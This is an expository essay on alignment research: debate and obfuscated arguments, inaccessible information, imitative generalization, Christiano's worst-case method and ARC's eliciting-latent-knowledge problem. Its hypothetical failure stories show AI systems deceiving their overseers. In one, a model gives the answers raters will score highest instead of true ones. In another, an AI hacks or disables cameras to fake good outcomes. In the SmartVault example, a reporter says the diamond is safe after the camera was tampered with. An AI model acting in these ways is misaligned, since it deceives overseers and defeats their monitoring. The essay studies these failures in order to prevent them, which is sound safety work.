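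Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI systems, though unable to work through huge problems in full, would have clever ways of representing them and could explain the important parts to a judge. They later decided this was too optimistic. They argued that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may flip coins to decide what to check, as long as his chance of being wrong stays small. MA is therefore NP with randomness in the checking, and many theorists suspect that the two classes are the same. In the 2018 analogy, NP corresponded to training a single agent on human ratings, so on this analysis adding an opponent gains little in theory.

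Debate might still help in practice, because a model trained to imitate a human judge could check far more steps than a person has time to read. People could then trust arguments too large to check themselves. But these arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters, and Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that small.

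They saw the same gap between what human experts know and what those experts can prove. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write an argument of reasonable length in which a layperson could check every step. The expert relies on sophisticated concepts and trusts them partly because of experience. Translating the answer into steps a layperson can follow may produce an argument so long that the expert can no longer tell whether every step is right.

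### The same failure in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can fail in the same way. In reply to a commenter, one of the researchers explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division of the problem into subquestions, some of which the model cannot answer. This can look the same as a good division that leads to the right answer, and the only sure way to tell them apart is to examine the whole tree of subquestions.

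RSA-2048 shows how this might happen. Suppose the person at the top divides the possible values of the smaller prime factor into 1,024 ranges, all equally likely to contain it, and asks an assistant about each. Each assistant's best guess is "no factor here", which is right for 1,023 ranges and wrong for one. The person combines these answers and concludes that RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factor, which is certainly wrong even though every assistant answered as well as it could.

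If each assistant said it was only 99.9% sure, the person could see that the small doubts add up. But a good way of dividing a hard problem may also leave many small doubts, so the person would need to know whether the assistants are uncertain because the problem is complicated or because they have no way to answer the questions.

### Two proposed fixes

One commenter on *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand. The honest debater could then quote any passage that was unsupported or contradicted another. One of the researchers agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it works only if the argument is short enough to write down, so it cannot take debate beyond MA. The original hope was that a short debate could settle an exponentially longer argument.

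Another commenter proposed a separate debate about whether the liar's argument was obfuscated. The researchers thought this was the obvious next step, but they expected the honest debater to have trouble proving obfuscation. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to give a reason that a layperson can check. Barnes thought she might notice a suspicious argument in mechanics, where reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces. In quantum physics, she would not know what a normal argument looked like, and the judge may lack that knowledge in every debate.

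Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with pointing out years earlier that debate might fail when the best strategy is too hard to compute. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues had imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice names the exact lemma where the first mistake occurs. The debate can then focus on that lemma, but only because Alice knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano said their new point was that, in ordinary debates, a liar could often keep an opponent from locating the mistake without the judge noticing anything unusual.

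Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, as some later debate protocols attempt to do. The other was to find a way to trust what models learn from data without checking it through debate, which is why they turned to an approach called learning the prior.

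## What if a model knows things that no argument can show?

An obfuscated argument contains one error that is hard to find among many small steps, but some knowledge does not come from steps. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step, as in logic or arithmetic, or by absorbing patterns from data. Amplification and debate deal with the first kind, because a person can check a step. If a model believes something only because similar beliefs have worked well before, the judge has no step to check.

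Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater says that reasoning about energy is more likely to solve a certain problem than reasoning about forces. It bases this on experience with many problems and has no proof. The other debater claims to have had the opposite experience. In principle, they could settle this as in the prime-counting game, by halving the set of training examples until they disagreed about only one. But they would have to do this for every rule of thumb in every debate.

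They would also need information that a trained model no longer has. Christiano explained in the comments on *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) that justifying such a rule requires intermediate results, such as a summary of each half of the data. With about a million examples, repeated halving produces about a million summaries. The model cannot memorise them all, and recalculating them would take far more work than it can do while answering a question.

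### Facts that people cannot check

In June 2020, Christiano described why this kind of knowledge could be dangerous. He called a fact accessible if it meets either of two conditions:

- People can check it, using other accessible facts if they need to.
- The simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also gets this one right.

Everything else is inaccessible information. His examples came in pairs, including these:

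| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What does my bank statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
| What is on my computer screen? | Has someone broken into my computer? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

A model that learns to predict events a day ahead may also correctly predict events a year ahead. Christiano did not know whether it would, and developers cannot wait a year to check each answer.

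Models pick up inaccessible information because it helps them predict accessible information. A model that predicts what Alice will say probably represents something about her thoughts. But learning to predict her words does not teach it to describe those thoughts, which would take extra machinery for translating its representation into language. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* compares this to a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts later ones. They still have no theory of gravity, even if the network contains something equivalent to one.

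### Why training may reward plausible answers

Developers could try to train the model to describe what it knows by rewarding correct answers to questions they can check, and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. Christiano compared two models that this training might produce. Asked whether Alice is really happy, the first would translate its picture of Alice's mind into words. The second would give the answer it predicts its trainers would rate most highly.

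The second model scores at least as well as the first. When people can check the answer, both models give the true one because it scores highest. When people can't check, the second model gives whatever answer sounds most believable, while the first may lose points because the truth sometimes sounds slightly wrong. The second model may also be simpler. A capable model can already predict how people will react, so the second model only needs a rule that replaces each question with "Which answer will score best?", while the first needs the translation machinery.

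A weak model might not understand its training well enough to do this, but Christiano expected the strategic approach to score just as well by the time models reached human level. He noticed that it also takes slightly more computation, because the model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. Developers could therefore try to favour models that use less computation. But machine learning relies on favouring simple models, and replacing that preference could make the systems less capable. How to get the first model instead of the second became the central question of later work on eliciting latent knowledge.

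### The cost of doing without

Developers might decide to use only facts they can check. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, trying two options and keeping the one that does better on an easily measured target. The company would use up whatever it did not measure, so its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and its research would stop. He thought that people who relied only on facts they could check would lose to AI systems that also planned with facts that people could not check, just as this company would lose to its competitors.

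To direct an AI well, people need to know specifically whether a plan would leave them in a good position, but a dangerous AI only needs some long-term goal that it can pursue by gaining influence. For example, a model that can predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes might also be able to predict it over the next 50 years, and plan accordingly.

Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because models would eventually have knowledge that the amplified team could not produce. He still saw several possible ways to draw that knowledge out. One reviewer doubted that these would make safe AI competitive, and expected any such method to either reduce performance or create a new weakness.

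*My research methodology* gives a more concrete version of the problem, about events that no camera shows:

1. An AI watches a large number of videos, and training searches for a model of the physical world that predicts them.
2. The resulting model also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable, and nothing else can easily replace them.
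3. Finding the model took far more computation than the AI can do while answering a question, so nobody can divide that work among assistants or debaters.
4. The AI then proposes a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view eventually hack the cameras, which show people a convincing fiction.

People who refuse to use the model lose its valuable predictions. If they use it, they may approve the plan because the predicted video looks excellent. The model represents what the hidden computers will do, but amplification gives people no way to ask about it.

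### What an overseer would have to know

Christiano told Wei Dai that he had already discussed the same kinds of hard cases in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which tries to define what a good enough overseer would know. He called an overseer "ascription universal" if it is always better informed than any computation it has to oversee, given slightly more resources than that computation.

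The word "ascription" is there because most computations do not state their beliefs, so observers have to infer them. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can infer from its moves that it treats a certain position as lost. A universal overseer's own beliefs have to be at least as good as any that people could reasonably ascribe to the computation in this way.

A better-informed overseer can still be further from the truth on some questions, because a badly informed guess is sometimes lucky. Christiano's test is whose beliefs an observer would trust. Suppose a universal overseer thinks a plan has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, while the computation's behaviour implies 80%. An observer who learns both figures should still say 30%, because they expect the overseer to have taken account of everything useful that the computation knew. If a computation designs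 a computer with a working backdoor, a universal overseer also knows about the backdoor.

Whether an overseer counts as universal depends on what the observer knows. A debate judged by Alice cannot be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes she knows everything he knows. This made it harder to combine universality with showing human workers only small inputs, because that restriction loses some of the workers' knowledge, as Dai had illustrated with translation. Christiano thought the difficulty was probably manageable and called his definition preliminary.

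He was most worried about computations that people trust only because they work. Such a computation might search through many programs, find one that answers a set of past questions correctly, and use it to answer new ones. If that program reasons from a few rules, the overseer can follow the rules, see that they explain the past answers, and learn to trust them. But the program might simulate a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. It would then contain a lot of information about Alice and Bob without any explicit reference to them.

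To get this information, the overseer would need what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, a statement of how arrangements of atoms correspond to facts about people. He hoped that the right hypothesis would be recognizable because it would explain facts that the atoms alone did not, and that finding it would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He described this part of his thinking as extremely informal.

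### Learning the prior

In July 2020, Christiano proposed a way for people to gain the knowledge that a model absorbs from data. A prior is a judgement of how plausible something is before seeing the data. Neural networks have an implicit prior, which depends on technical details of their training and can be very different from a person's. Christiano wanted a person's prior to determine what the system learned, so he called the approach learning the prior. Barnes renamed it imitative generalization and explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

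Her example was a set of labelled dog photos, D, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The developers want to label a second set, D′, in which some huskies are on grass. Their human labellers know what dogs are but don't know the breeds, and no reference books exist. An ordinary network might learn that a husky is a picture with many white pixels, which works perfectly on D and fails on D′. Imitative generalization works differently:

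1. Search over possible accounts, z, that a person can understand. Here, z is a written guide to labelling dogs.
2. Ask people how plausible each z is before they see the labelled photos.
3. Ask people to label photos from D on the assumption that z is true, and record how much probability they give to the correct labels.
4. Choose the account with the highest total score, called z*.
5. Give z* to people, ask them to label photos from D′, and train a model to imitate their answers.

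If x is a photo and y is its correct label, the score in step 4 is

log Prior(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over all the photos in D.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this follows Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a prior with evidence. People could not judge every possible guide on every photo, so models would learn to imitate their judgements in steps 2 and 3.

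In this invented example of how the scoring might work, D contains ten photos and the logarithms are in base 10, so each point represents a factor of ten.

| Guide | Prior | Probability given to each correct label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big, thick-coated dogs that resemble wolves | 1 in 100 | 90% | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Huskies are pictures with a lot of snow | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | −5 − 0.2 = −5.2 |
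| Huskies are small dogs with short legs | 1 in 100 | 20% | −2 − 7.0 = −9.0 |

The short-legged guide sounds reasonable but predicts the labels badly. The snow guide predicts them best, but people find it so implausible that the wolf guide still scores almost 600 times as high. Someone using the wolf guide will recognise a husky on grass.

In this example, the prior would protect the developers only temporarily. The snow guide is slightly easier to apply, so it gains about 0.023 points on each photo. After 128 photos with the same flaw, it would overcome its three-point disadvantage and win. The prior is a reliable way to choose between accounts only when they predict the data about equally well, as Barnes assumed the two husky descriptions would.

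Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, found it helpful to think of D as the past, D′ as the future, and z as a guide to reasoning about the future. A person applies the lessons of the past to the future, and the network only has to imitate that person on questions like those it trained on.

Even then, the network could behave badly on rare occasions. A commenter on Christiano's proposal imagined a model that trains on N answers and then gives 10N more, with a 1/(10N) chance that any given answer is catastrophic. There is only about a 10% chance of seeing a catastrophe during training, but about a 63% chance of one afterwards. Christiano agreed that developers would need other methods to prevent such rare failures, but said that without a scheme like his, they would not even know which answers were bad.

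### Writing down what a network knows

A guide to dog breeds might fit on a few pages, but to compete with a powerful AI, z would have to contain everything useful that the AI could have learned from its data. Christiano imagined z as a library of perhaps trillions of words, far too many for anyone to read. Two debaters could argue about what to predict if everything in the library were true, and show the judge only the relevant passages. Imitative generalization would therefore add to amplification and debate, and it would depend on those methods working.

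Some knowledge may not fit into words at all. Barnes told Filan that it would be horribly inefficient to write out all the knowledge in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. She suggested that z could instead be a neural network with written notes about what its parts do, such as a note that a particular neuron detects dog ears. Barnes compared this to helping a blind person label photos. A purely written guide would have to take them through each photo pixel by pixel, but with a network whose parts were labelled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat", they could work out a dog's breed.

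The notes might also be false. If a note describes a snow detector as a husky detector, the network still predicts every label in D. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and not to the ears, tail or coat, and judge the note implausible. It is unclear whether they could do this if the network's concepts were unfamiliar to them.

The simplest way to cheat is to use an account that consists of an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. People following it would get every answer in D right, but they would be trusting a system they don't understand, which is the original problem. Barnes wanted the human prior to count against such an account, so that one revealing more of the network's structure would be preferred. She did not know how to represent accounts in a way that achieved this and kept the search practical. Christiano had also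 warned that finding z might be much harder than training an ordinary network, which would make the method uncompetitive.

Barnes called imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and told Filan they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work. A later exposition, *notes on learning the prior*, treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan for alignment.

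### An account written in atoms

Christiano was more hopeful about amplification and debate after he proposed learning the prior, but he later found a way that method could fail too. In *My research methodology*, he supposed that the best account of the data describes the world entirely in terms of something like atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of. The computer that stores the data is also made of atoms, and there is an easy way to read the data directly from the simulation.

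The account now predicts the data without mentioning people, cameras or anything else its users care about. Adding a dictionary that explains which atoms make up a person and what it means for that person to be safe would make the whole account less likely to be true, without improving its predictions. If the dictionary lowers the account's prior plausibility by 30 points, for example, the account without it scores 30 points higher. The search therefore leaves out the information people wanted from it.

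In 2019, Christiano hoped that a bridge between atoms and people would be worth including because it would explain facts that the atoms alone did not. In this story, the atoms already explain every fact in the data, so the bridge explains nothing further.

He then found that the first version of the story contradicted itself. The simulation had to include the computer running it, and a computer cannot simulate itself in full detail while also simulating everything else. The problem remained for a realistic AI, though. It would have to describe some parts of the world more approximately, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply unfamiliar. An account in those concepts could predict the data just as well and would be just as uninformative about people.

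Christiano thought this problem broke the most obvious versions of imitative generalization, though he saw many obvious ways to try to fix it. He thought something like the revised story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method. He admitted that the story was even more exotic than his earlier ones, and said he included it partly to show how far he would stretch the word "plausible".

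## What did the turn to worst-case reasoning change?

Christiano gave up the obvious versions of imitative generalization because he could describe a situation in which they would fail, although he had no evidence that it would ever arise. *My research methodology*, published in March 2021, explains the reasoning behind such decisions. Christiano aimed to avoid "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of avoiding this depend on facts that nobody yet knows, such as what large neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He wanted a method that would work however those facts turned out.

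### Proposing and breaking algorithms

His research alternated between designing algorithms and looking for ways they could fail:

1. Propose a training algorithm that handles every problem found so far.
2. Tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that is egregiously misaligned or cannot compete with unsafe AI.
3. Fill in the details. If they contradict one another or something known about the world, discard the story and look for another.
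4. If the story holds up, revise or replace the algorithm.

Christiano's simplest example is the camera-hacking story without assistants or debaters. People rate the predicted videos themselves, and the AI chooses a plan whose video they would rate highly. He made the hack more concrete by supposing that the plan changes some configuration files, creating a security hole that no human understands, and sends a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker.

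People find it hard to picture a plan they could not understand, so a commenter described an AI that is as smart as an average person and is built by very dumb goblins. The goblins build it to assemble furniture, and reward it for the amount of finished furniture they see on video. They forget about anything that is out of sight for a few minutes. The AI learns to turn off its cameras and drag in furniture from the office next door. The goblins conclude that it creates furniture by magic, and hope it can help the office next door, where furniture keeps disappearing.

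Christiano sometimes discarded a whole group of stories by adding an assumption about the world. One was the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI could, by using similar strategies.

Christiano saw two ways the process could end well. If nobody could find a failure story for a precisely specified algorithm, developers should build it and see how it worked. If every algorithm failed and he had no new ideas, he would look for what the failure stories had in common and try to explain why alignment might be impossible. Even a simple case where misalignment seemed inevitable would help, because it could show what further assumptions any successful approach would need.

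### Why it might be faster

Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it typically behaves. Researchers can also use very simple or extreme examples, since the algorithm is supposed to work on those too. And they can start before they know what future AI will look like, because they consider a wide range of possibilities.

A commenter thought only the last of these reasons made the problem easier. Finding one failure is quick, but a successful algorithm has to survive every plausible story, and showing that it does might require the same understanding of its behaviour that Christiano hoped to do without. Christiano replied that researchers could work quickly until failures became hard to find, which was a long way off. He suspected that by then they would have "the right basic shape of an algorithm".

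Another commenter described the process as a case of counterexample-guided search, a technique used in programming-language research. The goal is to find a proposal that is safe in every plausible world. Checking each proposal against every world would take too long, so the search keeps a short list of worlds that broke earlier proposals. Each round only has to find one proposal that is safe in all the listed worlds and one new world that breaks it, which is then added to the list.

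In programming, a computer can sometimes prove that no counterexample remains, but Christiano's search stops when people cannot think of another, which might only mean that they have run out of ideas. He said that at that point he would try to explain why no failure story was possible, which might produce a strong argument for safety. He did not expect a complete proof, and thought that the practical work of building and testing the algorithm would eventually far exceed the theoretical work. For example, theorists might show that a safe method needs only a limited amount more resources than an unsafe one, but developers would still have to measure whether it needed 1.01 times as many or 101 times.

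### The chance of success

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance that people could find a method for which they couldn't tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. Later in the same post he defended the 50% figure. Many people had told him the task seemed impossible because any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He said his optimism came from intuition and that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis.

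He had felt almost hopeless ten years earlier and thought he had made a lot of progress since. His list of advances ended with imitative generalization, though he explained in the same post how its most obvious versions could fail. He also pointed out that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good in theory and keep working at larger scales, so a simple alignment algorithm might do the same.

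His other main reason was that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often have either a solution or a clear explanation of why they cannot be solved. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he had already been less worried about tricky mathematical problems than about the rest of alignment. By 2021 he was treating worst-case alignment as more like a theoretical problem. But he acknowledged that it was much less precise than most such problems, because nobody had defined "plausible story" or listed what an algorithm could assume about the world.

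Christiano also felt that people should be able to avoid egregious misalignment if they understood their own methods well enough, so he found it a strange way to fail. The original post called it "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky found this description bizarre because he considered such misalignment the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and the phrase no longer appears in the post. The two men were partly talking about different things, since Christiano did not think careless training was safe and expected AI trained on human ratings to start deceiving its raters eventually. Anyone who doubts that people could prevent egregious misalignment by understanding their methods has less reason to accept his estimate.

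### What had changed since 2018

In the 2018 exchange, the critic had to do much of the work of finding objections. Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that amplification could not handle. Yudkowsky found this difficult because he was not sure he understood the system, and because the clearest example would be a task that nobody yet knew how to program. He chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization. Christiano replied that amplification could probably do things that Christiano himself found even harder, but that he did not know what Yudkowsky would consider harder. Under the 2021 method, the person proposing an algorithm also tries to break it, so the search for objections can start before a critic understands the proposal.

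The turn to worst-case reasoning also lowered the standard an objection had to meet. In 2018 Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky showed that informed oversight or reliable behaviour was impossible. In 2021 a single plausible failure was enough to reject an algorithm. One danger Christiano had wanted to study by experiment in 2018 was that aligned workers could together carry out harmful optimization. Under the 2021 rule, a detailed story of how this could happen would probably have been enough to reject the version of amplification it applied to.

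The method also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that Christiano left too many variables open. A vague proposal can survive criticism because its supporters can change the details whenever someone objects. When Christiano could not find a failure in a vague proposal, he made it more precise, which made failures easier to find.

When one version of an approach failed, he still looked for a revision that handled the failure instead of automatically abandoning the whole approach. Critics could therefore still feel that the proposal kept changing as they criticized it. But each revision now had to handle every failure found so far.

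Parts of the method predate 2021. Christiano had described the camera example and its failure in *An unaligned benchmark* (2018), and in 2020 he used a similar story against amplification and debate. He told Rohin Shah that while he and Irving were still at OpenAI, he had focused on the worst case more than Irving did. In 2021 he added a general rule for when to reject an algorithm and what to do next.

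"Worst case" had also taken on a broader meaning. Christiano's earlier techniques for worst-case performance involved looking for situations in which a particular trained model would behave badly. The 2021 method also involves considering what kind of model might result from training.

### What counts as plausible?

Shah liked having a specific algorithm to discuss, but he could not see how Christiano decided which failure stories counted. Shah thought he could object to any algorithm on the grounds that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an AI learns or how it will use them in new circumstances. Christiano answered that a story has to describe how something bad happens. He might start with "the algorithm fails and everyone dies", but would then ask what kind of model training had produced. That model would have to perform well in training and still be able to kill people in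 other circumstances. If another model would perform better in training, or be easier to learn, he could reject the story.

Shah then offered a general template in which developers fail to consider some situation when training a model, and the model learns a rule that works in every situation they did consider but fails in that one. Christiano said he basically started there, but would still want to know what about the rule and the situation made the result deadly. He could not keep adding detail until he had specified all of a model's billion parameters, so he stopped when the story seemed plausible enough. Shah concluded that they did not really disagree, but that the method required a kind of intuition he lacked.

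Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for AI forecasts, distinguished five grades of caution, which raised the question of how unlikely a story could be and still count as plausible. Christiano counted a story as plausible if all its details could fit with what he knew about the world, and he set no minimum probability. A very strict standard might reject every useful algorithm, but a looser one might miss the failure that eventually happens.

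Adding assumptions makes this choice even more important. One commenter had designed an agent with safety interlocks, features that make it easier for people to keep control. The commenter admitted that one could always invent a highly unlikely story in which the interlocks failed, and asked whether Christiano would let researchers assume that the risk was very low. Allowing that assumption would mean the method was no longer purely worst-case, but without it the method might reject a design that was safe enough to use.

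Ben Pace, who helps run the forum where Christiano posted the essay, later reviewed it and called it his favourite of Christiano's posts. But he noted that it takes judgement to decide what counts as a plausible failure, a sufficiently precise algorithm or a doomed approach. He was also unsure about the early step of using AI assistants to evaluate other AI systems, because it might assume that people already know how to build aligned assistants.

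A user named Ofer turned that worry into a failure story for every competitive method that relies on helper models. The helper must be useful enough to make other AI safer, but weak enough that people can tell without further help whether it is dangerous, and there may be no such model. Ofer compared this to the evolution of humans from the first mammal. The first mammal was too weak to be dangerous but could not have helped with AI safety, while humans might be able to help but do not meet the second condition. Ofer saw no animal in between that met both.

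### Unrealistic models

Christiano's stories often involve an AI that reasons very simply, perhaps by simulating physics or drawing logical conclusions from fixed rules. He agreed that real neural networks would not be so simple. But he expected powerful ones to do similar things as part of their reasoning, and doubted that an alignment method that failed on simple reasoning would work on complex reasoning. People may find it easier to identify some part they understand in a larger, messier network, but they are less likely to understand every part.

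This is a good reason to test methods on simple cases first, but a weaker reason to reject every method that fails one. A method could fail on an imaginary physics simulator and still work on the networks that developers build. Christiano thought it more plausible that a method would work on simple reasoning but fail on complex reasoning, and said he would then move on to the more complex cases.

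### The lesson of cryptography

Christiano saw a precedent in early cryptography, where researchers also began with stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually developed exact definitions of security. Wei Dai thought this history should make Christiano much more pessimistic. Dai said that the definitions took decades to develop and that all of the first public-key systems people used turned out to be insecure. (Public-key systems let people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.) Dai expected alignment to be harder still, because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments harder to run. Dai also thought an almost correct method might do harm by making developers feel safe enough to go ahead.

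Christiano replied that theorists usually find it easy to describe possible attacks on real systems, and that the systems stay vulnerable because people do not care enough to fix them. He also understood security proofs to rule out only certain kinds of attack. He suggested checking this with SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. He guessed that somebody already knew of an important gap in its security proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

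If that is right, people who look hard for failures usually find them, which is what Christiano's method requires. But he was guessing after a quick look at one paper, and he said that studying real examples of subtle, surprising mistakes might make him more pessimistic. He also questioned the comparison with cryptography, because cryptographers have to defend against attackers who already exist, whereas he hoped to avoid creating an adversary.

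Dai asked what else Christiano would want before allowing an AI to become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said he would want a lot more work before using an algorithm where failure could be catastrophic. Ideally, researchers would prove whatever key properties they could and test the system on inputs chosen to make it fail. They would also change the training in ways that seemed as harmful as possible without violating the safety argument's assumptions, and check whether the system still behaved well.

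## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and does it escape the earlier objections?

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded that year, applied his worst-case method to the problem of the hacked cameras. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how developers could train a model to report what it knows about events that no camera shows, a problem they called ELK. They had no exact definition of "knows", so they looked for clear cases, such as a model that correctly predicts a camera will show a diamond only because it has worked out that someone will tamper with the camera.

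### The SmartVault

Their main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and a large number of mechanical devices. The devices are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI does it:

1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow.
2. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
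3. A search tries many sequences of actions, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video looks best.

The best-looking video might come from a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. More cameras would stop simple tricks, but a capable enough search might find a plan that fools all of them. Sending a guard to visit the vault and write a report only adds another kind of sensor, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

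Christiano and colleagues proposed giving the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer people's questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so any tampering is easy to spot, and people label what happened. The developers hope the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

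In *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues made this concrete by supposing that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

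- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the person's terms. It finds the points occupied by the diamond and reports where they are.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
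|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only situations like the first two, in which the reporters agree, so both get the same score and nothing in the data favours the honest one. Human mistakes would favour the human simulator. If people mislabelled 10 of 10,000 examples, it could match all 10,000 labels, while an accurate direct translator would match only 9,990. Christiano and colleagues mostly ignored such mistakes because the problem was hard enough without them.

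Christiano had compared a similar pair of models in his 2020 writing on inaccessible information. Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem has the same structure, since two programs earn equal scores but only one does what people want. ELK restates that problem with a specific unwanted program, which makes it easier to study. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that Yudkowsky had discussed essentially the same counterexample under the heading "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". They thought he was more concerned with faulty labels, while they worried that training would favor the human simulator because human reasoning might be simpler to represent.

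### Better labels from people

Christiano and colleagues present the rest of the argument as a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes how they could fail. The breaker has to show that the model understands a question but gives a plainly wrong answer, despite knowing that it is wrong.

One proposal is to have a human operator run the vault and try to fool human observers. Suppose there are 100 software flaws a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened and can label it correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observer is penalized.

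But a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, but it would fail later if the vault's AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

### Better labels from amplification and debate

The builder next tries to improve what people know. AI assistants could propose theories, run experiments and explain the results, and the better-informed operator could then create and label harder cases. Amplification, debate and the related method of recursive reward modelling are ways to train such assistants. Christiano and colleagues knew of many possible problems with these methods, but for the sake of argument they set them all aside and assumed that the assistants in their example are as honest and useful as the assistants' abilities and resources allow.

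ARC's counterexample was that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent is the standard step-by-step way to train a neural network, and the predictor gets its knowledge from it. People and their assistants get theirs through hypotheses, experiments and arguments, and they understand each change they make to their picture of the world. There is no particular reason why the two processes should learn the same things at the same cost. The counterexample goes as follows:

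1. A solution has to be competitive, so it may use only slightly more computation than an unsafe AI needs.
2. Some knowledge may take far more computation to learn in a form people can understand than to learn by gradient descent.
3. When the budget runs out, the predictor therefore still knows things that the assistants have not been able to teach anyone.
4. Training produces a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the budget allows. Its training answers all look correct to people and their assistants.
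5. The vault's AI uses the missing knowledge to tamper with the camera, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

Suppose developers use 100 units of resources to train the predictor and have another 10 available, but explaining everything it knows would take 5,000. Honest assistants would run out long before they finished. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a future version of AlphaFold. It might predict protein shapes very well, while a model that could explain why a protein folds in a particular way might take far more resources to train.

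ARC's counterexample differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the mistake. In ARC's counterexample, every argument the debaters make may be sound, but they lack the resources to make all the arguments people need. This is closer to Barnes's worry about rules of thumb learned from data, and to Dai's worry that people working on small pieces of a text would lose a translator's skill. ARC restated this kind of objection as a claim about the resources required, and described the dishonest reporter that could result.

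ARC showed only that such a gap seemed plausible. Christiano and colleagues said a builder could still win by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Someone might also show that simulating such well-informed people is too slow or complicated for training to favour, or that the simulation would get every answer right. But by this time Christiano thought the worst difficulties for amplification and debate were those that remained even if both methods worked.

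Imitative generalization might close the gap, but as Christiano had already found, the best account of the data might leave out human concepts such as diamonds. Christiano and colleagues compared this to aliens giving people the code for a simulation of our universe and a way to watch ourselves inside it. People might need only a few years to see how the code corresponds to everyday objects, even if discovering the code themselves would have taken tens of thousands. But nobody knew a general way to recognise the right correspondence, so a search for a reporter could again end with a human simulator.

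### Looking inside the reporter

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, differences in how they work might. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that developers could add to a reporter's training score:

- **Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the two networks. But if the predictor's concepts are different enough from human ones, the dictionary could be more complex than the model.
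- **Computation time.** A direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables and the answer depends on many of them, looking them up may take longer than simulating a person.
- **Dependence on downstream results.** The predictor usually works out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so developers could penalise a reporter for waiting for the video. But a robber might rig the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. In that case, the predictor can tell what people will believe before it knows whether the theft will happen.

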